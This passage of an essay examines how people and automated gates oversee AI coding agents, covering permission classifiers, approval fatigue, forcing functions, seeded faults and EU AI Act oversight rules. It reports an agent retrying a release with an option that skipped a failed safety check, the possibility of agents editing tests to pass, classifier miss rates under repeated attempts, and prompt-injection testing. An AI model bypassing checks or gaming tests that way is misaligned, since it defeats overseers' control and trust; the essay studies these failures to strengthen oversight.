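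Some faults are easy to see but hard to define, so the system can require evidence that the agent at least tried the relevant case. For the checkout page, it could refuse delivery until it has a screenshot of every state, including an empty basket, an expired code, a declined card and a payment that timed out. A missing picture then serves the same purpose as the spring left in Shingo's dish. The system can confirm that the pictures exist, but somebody or something still has to judge them. A screenshot wouldn't reveal the discount fault, because the total on the screen is correct, so the evidence would also have to include the payment service's record of the charge. Having the testing software take the screenshots is safer, because an agent could submit the same screen several times.

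Finally, the shop can limit the damage by releasing the page in stages. Suppose it takes 5,000 orders a day and one customer in ten uses a code. If everyone gets the new page and someone notices the fault after a day, 500 customers have paid too much. Releasing the page to only 2% of customers on the first day would reduce that to ten. Software that compares each charge with the total on the screen could halt the release after the first mismatch.

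However, a small first stage can easily miss a rare fault, just as a small random sample of pages can. Undoing a release also doesn't reverse all its effects. The shop can restore the old page in moments, but it has to refund each customer and can't recall the emails it has sent.

### The argument for gates

The argument that gates are more reliable than sustained attention can be set out in four steps:

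1. A reviewer's attention varies, so the reviewer will sometimes miss a fault that they are able to catch.
2. A condition that the system enforces applies in the same way to every item.
3. Somebody can write the fault down as such a condition.
4. Therefore, the gate is more reliable than the reviewer for that fault.

Attention varies, though by very different amounts. The English mammogram readers' performance barely declined over 200 cases, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start. A reviewer's average hit rate matters more than how much it varies. A check that always catches half of all faults is worse than a reviewer whose hit rate falls from 80% to 60% during the day.

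A gate can be far better than a person at catching faults that are easy to specify, though few faults in a web page are. *Unreliable numbers* cites data-entry experiments in which checking by eye left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, where people enter the data twice and compare the two versions. Software can make that comparison without understanding the data, since any difference means at least one entry is wrong.

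A fixed test should give the same page the same verdict every time, while a classifier's reliability depends more on its input. The block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed at 89% throughout the paid testers' sessions. But when Anthropic tried an earlier version in March 2026 on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

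The classifier's miss rate also depends on the type of case. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find the classifier's weaknesses. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the second test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

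Repeated attempts can also weaken a gate. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and may try something else. If every dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to fail together and the agent usually finds a safer approach. The risk is still a good reason to limit attempts, and Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

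### Faults that a gate lets through

The argument for automated gates is weakest where it assumes that someone can specify the fault in advance. The software engineering site Understanding Data describes a project with type checks, property tests, browser checks and other automated gates, and says they verify only the properties the project's author already knew to encode. Its example is a database migration that passes every test and then breaks during the rollout.

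The classifier's coverage has a similar limit. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because people can review those edits later. The discount fault is such an edit, so the classifier's high block rate for dangerous commands does not protect the shop from it.

A gate can also enforce the wrong rule. If the brief doesn't say whether the discount covers delivery and the author of the discount test guesses wrong, the gate will reject every correct page and accept pages with the same mistake. Two human reviewers might have disagreed about the delivery charge, and someone would then have asked the owner. The gate applies the same interpretation every time, so the ambiguity could stay hidden until a customer complains.

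People and agents can get past a gate without meeting its purpose. Norman describes the dead man's switch, which stops a train or a chainsaw when the operator lets go. Some operators tied the switch down, so designers made versions that need medium pressure, repeated presses or answers to questions. In one case from Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour, a software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. An agent that can edit the discount test could likewise make it expect the full price. To prevent this, the shop would have to deny the agent permission to edit the test.

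An AI model that checks another model's work may make the same mistakes. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus warns that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may miss the weaknesses the writer tends to produce. Two AI reviewers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they had identical blind spots. Monperrus recommends using several reviewers built on different models, and lists how much their blind spots overlap as an open research question.

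Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from its classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get a command approved. This doesn't help if both models have learned to make the same mistakes about what is dangerous.

### When the gate is a signature

A compulsory human sign-off still depends on attention, even though nothing can proceed without it. The system requires the reviewer to click "approve" but doesn't ensure that they read what they are approving.

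Surgical checklists show how much a compulsory practice can change. The World Health Organization developed a 19-item list to reduce major complications, and Haynes and colleagues reported the first trial in 2009. After eight hospitals around the world introduced the list, deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, according to *Surgical checklists*. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that the UK and Canada later made such lists mandatory.

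In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared 109,341 Ontario patients from before hospitals adopted a surgical checklist with 106,360 from afterwards, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. They found no significant fall in deaths or complications. The study was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the first trial. If 1% of patients had died beforehand, a 47% fall would have meant about 500 fewer deaths.

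Other hospitals have had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies. In one of them, a British study of 965 orthopaedic patients, complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, which could be chance. An American hospital group also trained, monitored and coached its surgical teams. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and infections across all types of surgery hardly changed.

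Several factors may explain why Ontario's results differed from the first trial's. The first trial compared patients before and after the change without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. Its hospitals had also agreed to take part and knew researchers were measuring the results. Teams that use a checklist because the rules require it may tick the boxes without having the conversation the boxes are meant to prompt, and observers in Colorado found that teams often used their checklists incompletely.

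If ticking boxes was the problem, the mandate was weak because it could enforce the ticking but not the checks. The wire at General Motors detects the nut directly, while a checklist would rely on the operator to report whether it was there. Similarly, a required box labelled "I tested a discount code" only ensures that the reviewer ticks it, whereas requiring a record of a test payment means that someone, or some software, has to make the payment.

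### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared its classifier with human approval in ordinary use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

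At that severity level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the automatic ones. Anthropic found a gap at every level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, 63 of each contained serious harm, and the system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share would be 6.3%. If blocked commands triggered extra flags and it flagged 2,625 automatic sessions, the share would be 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the proportion flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

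Users also chose the mode themselves. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto who normally uses automatic mode but checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious harm, and manual review will appear to cause that harm. Session length may bias the comparison the other way. Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in automatic mode, so if those sessions also last longer, each has more opportunities to go wrong.

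Using a model as the grader is another problem. If the model wrongly treated actions as having the user's consent, as the March classifier often did, it would leave some harmful ones out of the 2.4%. Human graders could check a sample of both kinds of session without knowing which mode the user had chosen.

The result therefore agrees with the experiment on paid testers but adds only a little to it. A fairer comparison would assign users or sessions to a mode at random and count serious harm in all of them.

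Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is even less informative about the gate. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent read during its tasks. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in automatic mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest models with all permission checks off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

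### Gates that people switch off

An enforced condition works reliably only while people leave it in place. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) draws on a questionnaire answered by about 1,000 German safety experts and an examination of some 200 machines. The experts estimated that people had disabled protective devices, permanently or at times, on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body. Most of the affected machines were recent models. In some cases, the supplier had explained how to disable the device and provided the tools.

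The 37% is an expert estimate, but later work also suggests that the problem is common. In a small study published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, managers and operators regarded defeating the interlocks on computer-controlled machines as normal. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) notes that stricter rules in Germany haven't ended the practice. In a survey of almost 850 safety professionals, described in DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, workers defeated devices more often where supervisors tolerated it.

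People usually defeat machine guards to get work done. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) explains that machines often lack a safe way for people to set them up, adjust them or clear a fault. Someone who has to see the machine moving in order to adjust it will defeat a guard that stops it whenever the door opens.

Claude Code users have treated approval prompts similarly. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Some rules allowed any command. Others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

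Anthropic gives figures of 5% and 43% for these two groups but doesn't make clear whether they are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Anywhere from a quarter to nearly half of users could therefore have broad rules. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic published these numbers to promote an alternative to prompts. Some of the behaviour is harmless, since it makes sense to stop asking about a command that only runs tests, and someone working in a sealed environment may have little to lose. But even a perfect reviewer can't block a command without being prompted. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, perfect reviewers would stop at most 75% of those commands, fewer than an always-on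 classifier that blocked 89%.

Gates are more likely to stay in use if they seldom interrupt people. NIOSH says that the best engineering controls prevent users from interfering with them and don't make the work harder. Lockton contrasts two interlocks. Most cash machines return the card before they release the money, which helps people remember the card. But devices that stopped a car from starting until the driver fastened the seat belt were very unpopular.

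The classifier follows the same principle, since it interrupts only when it blocks something. Gusto adopted it partly because repeated prompts were pushing engineers to bypass the checks. About 10% of the company's sessions have included a block. Automatic mode also ignores the user's broadest allow-rules, but those rules apply again when the user switches modes, so the gate is structural only in automatic mode.

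### Whether people should stop reading code

If gates are more reliable and people rarely read carefully, requiring a person to approve every change may seem pointless. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that teams should end mandatory human review for most code. He says agents can now meet all the goals of review, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge, at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and the queue for human approval grows as agents write more code. Reviewers then approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass.

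Under his proposal, agents other than the author would review each change, and automated gates would enforce test coverage and security scans. People would step in when the agents were uncertain or a change crossed a risk threshold. He would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must take legal responsibility.

The evidence on approval prompts gives some support to Monperrus's view of rubber-stamping. His evidence that agents are good reviewers is thinner. Much of it concerns writing code, such as agents' scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses tests to check whether agents have fixed real reported problems. An agent could do well on that benchmark and still miss faults in another agent's work. Monperrus says that nobody has yet properly compared people and agents as reviewers, and that without such a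 comparison, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence. It is therefore hard to accept his claim that the drawbacks of human review of routine changes already outweigh its benefits.

Understanding Data agrees that nobody can read everything. It considers "pretend review" worse than openly skipping review, because the approval tells everyone else that a person understood the change. But it argues that gates should save human attention for the faults that gates can't catch. A person who checks by eye what software could check wastes time they could have spent on a risky change to payments.

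The site sets a reviewer's limit at 400 lines an hour. That figure is poorly supported, but the argument depends only on careful reading having some limit. The site's author built a tool that groups the changed files by how data flows between them and puts the riskiest groups first. Reading also teaches the team how its agents fail, and each lesson can become a new test. Once the team trusts the checks for one category of change, it can stop reading that category and keep reading the rest. If it stopped reading everything at once, it would have fewer ways to discover what its tests had missed.

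In *Party of One for Code Review!*, the programmer Kent Beck admits that before AI arrived, he and his colleagues were approving each other's changes without really understanding them. He now works alone with an agent and wants to learn from a review whether the change does what he intended and whether the code is still easy to modify. He uses an AI reviewer from CodeRabbit, which sponsored his article, and likens it to a very thorough checklist. He would still rather work alongside another person who argues with him.

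Monperrus and Understanding Data would both let software do much of the checking and have people review risky changes. They differ mainly over who should decide which changes are safe to leave unread. An agent that has misunderstood the discount may be confident in its mistake, and another agent may agree with it, so neither would ask for human review. A fixed rule that requires a person to review every change to the payment code doesn't depend on the agents' confidence.

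For routine changes, evidence could settle much of the dispute. Monperrus suggests measuring the share of planted or independently confirmed faults that agents catch, and the share that reach users after the agents approve the code. A team could collect both figures for one category, such as updates to the shop's help pages, before deciding to stop reading those changes.

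## How to arrange the human part of the review

Changing the reviewer's task can help people catch more of an AI system's mistakes, but the gains are uneven, and some changes mainly make reviewers faster or more confident. Many organisations depend on these reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A team that changes its review process should measure the result, most directly by planting known faults in the work and checking whether reviewers catch them.

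### Plans and results instead of single actions

A reviewer can approve a plan with one decision, while approving every action might take fifty. Users also reject plans far more often than single commands. If the plan for the checkout page wrongly applies the discount to delivery, the shop's owner can correct it before the agent writes any code.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users who helped an AI assistant plan a task sometimes made the plan worse. Involving users while the assistant carried out the plan significantly improved the results of only one task, in which they could correct its choice of travel itinerary.

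An agent can also make mistakes when carrying out a good plan. The plan for the checkout page could correctly subtract the discount from the charge, and the code could still send the full price to the payment service. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

To review the result, a person has to find out what the agent did, and the agent's own account may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, people used the agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save money. The pizza order went wrong in one of nine attempts, and the aquarium answer was wrong in ten of 12. One participant read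 in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed this, but the basket held only two.

The researchers then tried different summaries of finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable. In the last study, a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. Their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but faster review alone doesn't show that review has improved.

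*When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a Google team that has stopped arguing over the style of agent-written code and concentrates on its overall design. For each pull request, AI writes a guide to what has changed, what might break and how risky the change is. Boonstra gives no measurements of the effect. Such a guide could save time, but an agent that overlooked the discount fault would probably leave it out of the guide too.

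A person therefore needs to review the plan for the checkout page, to check that the agent has understood the request, and also review the page in use. It is still worthwhile for a person to approve individually the few actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a payment.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

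| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient across all meals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, though people with no AI did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three steps worked about equally well, so answering first had no special advantage over waiting.

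The forcing steps hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals and, judging by the totals, people who went through a forcing step did about five percentage points worse on those meals, which cancelled most of the gain on the rest. They also rated the system as more complex. When the AI was wrong and people also had to choose the best replacement, the steps significantly helped only those who enjoy demanding mental work.

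People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice may still abandon a correct answer once they see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge three defendants from witness statements, with supposed AI advice that was wrong in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. The first group then saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them gave the right answer this time, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

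At least 17 of the 49 people who had judged correctly gave up their answer. Only ten people in that group adopted the AI's verdict, which means many of the others must have changed to a "medium" probability of guilt. A review system could prevent this by keeping the first judgement and sending any disagreement to someone else. That would take a lot of time, because people are often wrong when they disagree with an AI. In the two cases where the advice was right, 63% of those who saw it before judging got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing it.

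*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs with an AI's help. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer, but because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its answer immediately made slightly better diagnoses. Deciding first is most useful when the person knows something the AI doesn't, as the shop's owner does about the discount.

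Forcing steps don't always work, even against wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

One experiment is closer to reviewing agents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

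People who looked for assumptions accepted the faulty plans least often. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, their advantage was significant only over people who answered what-if questions, not over people who answered no questions. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a forcing step.

Before opening a finished checkout page, a reviewer can write down what it should do. For a $50 order with a 10% discount code, they might write "charge $45". This takes a minute and gives them a reason to check the charge.

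### A second independent reader

If their errors were independent, two people who each catch 60% of faulty pages would together catch 84%. If each also wrongly flags 10% of sound pages, together they would wrongly flag 19%. The review also takes twice as long, and someone has to settle the disagreements.

Two readers miss some of the same cases, so adding a second reader helps less than it would if their misses were unrelated. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) pooled trials of mammogram reading. Two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements found about 8% more cancers than one reader and recalled about 6% fewer women. If one reader finds 80% of cancers, a second, equally good reader whose misses were unrelated would raise this to 96%, a 20% increase. The actual gain is probably smaller because some cancers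 are hard for everyone to spot and because the procedure sometimes overrules a reader who correctly flagged a cancer.

The second reader should not see the first one's verdict, because an approval, like a passed test, could discourage close checking. It also helps if the two readers look for different things. For example, one could test the payments while the other uses the page with only a keyboard. An AI model may be a better second reader than another person with the same training, because specialists and models found largely different defects when they inspected the same screens.

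### Session limits and rotation

Session limits are meant to stop reviewers before their attention fails, and rotation gives them a different task. Given the evidence on breaks, both are better suited to work whose pace the reviewer can't control than to reviewing finished pages.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which might also preserve the skills that reviewers need. For long-running agents, they suggest dividing oversight into shifts. At each handover, the next person has to work out what the agent has done and why. This is easier if the team changes reviewers between finished pages instead of halfway through a database migration.

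Boonstra's team introduced quiet hours so that agents' approval requests don't reach people in the evenings and at weekends. This delays some work, and Boonstra doesn't say whether reviewers catch more problems as a result.

### A checklist of interface states

A reviewer who opens the checkout page sees it working normally. A checklist can prompt them to check the empty and error states described earlier, enter a very long name or address, and complete a purchase on a phone and again with only a keyboard.

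The closest evidence comes from medicine and is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' decisions in practice cases, and another in which training in cognitive forcing didn't reduce their errors. Surgical checklists have also had uneven results.

Each item on the checklist for the checkout page should ask for something the reviewer can learn only by doing the check, such as the amount charged with a particular discount code. A long list takes time and encourages reviewers to tick items without checking them, so the team should remove an item once software can test it reliably.

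### How to measure whether review works

Airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds or misses it, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. This gives the screener practice and feedback and lets the airport measure a hit rate. A software team can test its reviewers in the same way by planting faults, called seeded faults, in the work they review. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command is a simple example.

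The number of planted faults needed depends on what the manager wants to learn. Suppose the manager wants to know whether a reviewer's hit rate is nearer 60% or 40%, and decides by whether the reviewer catches more than half of the planted faults. With 21 faults, a reviewer whose true rate is 60% would be misjudged about 17% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 65 faults.

Comparing two rates takes more, because both are uncertain. To tell 60% in the morning from 40% in the afternoon, the usual formula gives the number for each half of the day:

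n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The manager would need about 190 planted faults in all. A reviewer who reads 40 pages a day, two of them with a planted fault, would take 19 working weeks to get through that many. Ten reviewers together would need about two weeks, so planted faults are much better for judging a review process than for judging one person.

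Planted faults have to resemble the faults that matter. A reviewer who catches 60 out of 65 examples of overlapping text may never try a discount code, so a team should copy faults that have escaped in the past and report a separate hit rate for each important type. If 1% of pages are faulty, planting two faults in 40 pages makes faults about six times as common. People catch a larger share of faults when faults are common, so the measured hit rate will probably be higher than it would be without planted faults. The system must also block the release of any planted fault that the reviewer misses.

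The team can measure a reviewer's false alarm rate by including pages that someone else has confirmed as sound. If the reviewer flags ten of 100 such pages, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%. From this rate and the hit rate (the share of faulty pages the reviewer flags), the team can calculate sensitivity (d') and the response criterion, and choose a remedy to match. A reviewer who has become reluctant to object may improve when told which faults they missed, while one who can no longer tell good pages from bad may need rest or better information.

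Review times and approval streaks are much weaker evidence. If 1% of pages are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault would still approve 100 in a row 37% of the time. The mammogram readers sped up over a session without a significant loss of detection. Extreme values can still be informative, since nobody can test a payment form in four seconds. A record of what the reviewer did is better evidence, because it can show, for example, that they never entered a discount code and so can't have checked its effect on the charge.

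Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to assess staff. Reviewers would then have a reason to improve their numbers instead of reviewing well, for example by looking for planted faults and neglecting real ones.

### Proposals for developers and deployers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to do it. They would have developers add deliberate interruptions, reserve human approval for decisions that need it, and monitor how well people review. Organisations that deploy the agents would provide training, breaks and rotation, and assign reviewing to people with the right skills and incentives. The paper collects these proposals without testing them.

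| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence from people reviewing agents or AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before consequential actions | Developers | People refused 45% and 60% of bad requests in two simulations |
| Displays that direct attention | Developers | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found faster review but no clear gain in accuracy |
| Questions about assumptions | Developers | Ghosh and colleagues found no significant gain over asking nothing |
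| Recording a view before seeing the AI's | Developers | Tests used AI advice on single cases |
| Planted errors | Both | Anthropic used one to measure reviewers, without testing whether it improved them |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Deployers | Evidence comes from other jobs |
| Practice without AI, and rewards for careful review | Deployers | Apparently none |

The gaps reflect the state of the research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most work on overseeing AI is conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

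Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several measures. They point out that breaks, rotation, planted errors and separate roles don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time, so these measures can still help after it declines. A compulsory break is like a structural gate in this respect, although it guarantees only that the reviewer stops work.

The paper answers three objections, one of which is that agents do only modest harm to people's thinking and that people will adapt to them as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but the evidence that agents harm people's thinking is less certain.

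Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records are necessary but won't solve the problem, because people often don't read them closely and may trust a system more because it explains itself. Better tools also can't relieve someone who has too much to review. The results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support this argument, as their clearer display left people more confident when they missed mistakes.

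Mitchell and colleagues reject the remaining objection, that well-aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, will make oversight obsolete. They reply that no AI is that reliable yet, and that any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will make mistakes. They add that developers train AI systems partly on human approval. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed work, training could lead the systems to produce more of it, which would make review even harder. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

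### Why a person may be required anyway

A human reviewer can be necessary even if software detects faults better. Someone needs the authority to decide whether the discount should cover delivery, whether to release a page with a known fault, and when to stop an agent that is causing harm. Overcharged customers also need someone who can refund them and take responsibility for the mistake.

The person who signs off doesn't have to read every line. They could approve a checkout page, for example, from a record of the tests, the faults still open and the parts nobody has checked. Their signature would mean they accept the remaining risk, and it shouldn't count as another check for faults.

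Holding reviewers responsible for a release is fair only if they can refuse to approve it. A reviewer who faces a deadline and has no power to delay it may get the blame for a fault they had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Spatola warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater", and wants officials to be able to override a system in practice, as well as having the formal right to do so.

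### Article 14 and Green's criticism

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A coding agent that builds a checkout page would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

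The people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the system's output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

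These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Ben Green (2022) criticises rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human overseer gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public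 would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

A prison system in Catalonia illustrates his concern. Agudo and colleagues report that officials there disagree with RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Yet 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.2% covers all ratings, including low ones, many of which may be right. But an official who usually accepts the high ratings does little to protect prisoners from wrong ones.

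One reply to Green is that the AI Act doesn't rely on oversight alone. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy, so an overseer can't legally make up for a system that fails those requirements. Removing the overseer would also remove someone with the power to reverse a decision. These points answer the suggestion that human oversight is pointless, but they don't meet Green's demand for evidence. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but instructions and training have done little to prevent it.

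Green's demand and Article 14 are compatible. Before a credit-scoring system goes live, its provider could plant wrong scores among real cases and publish how many the overseers catch and how many correct scores they reject. If the overseers catch only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the provider would struggle to argue that people can oversee the system effectively. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require such a test, so regulators would have to ask for one.
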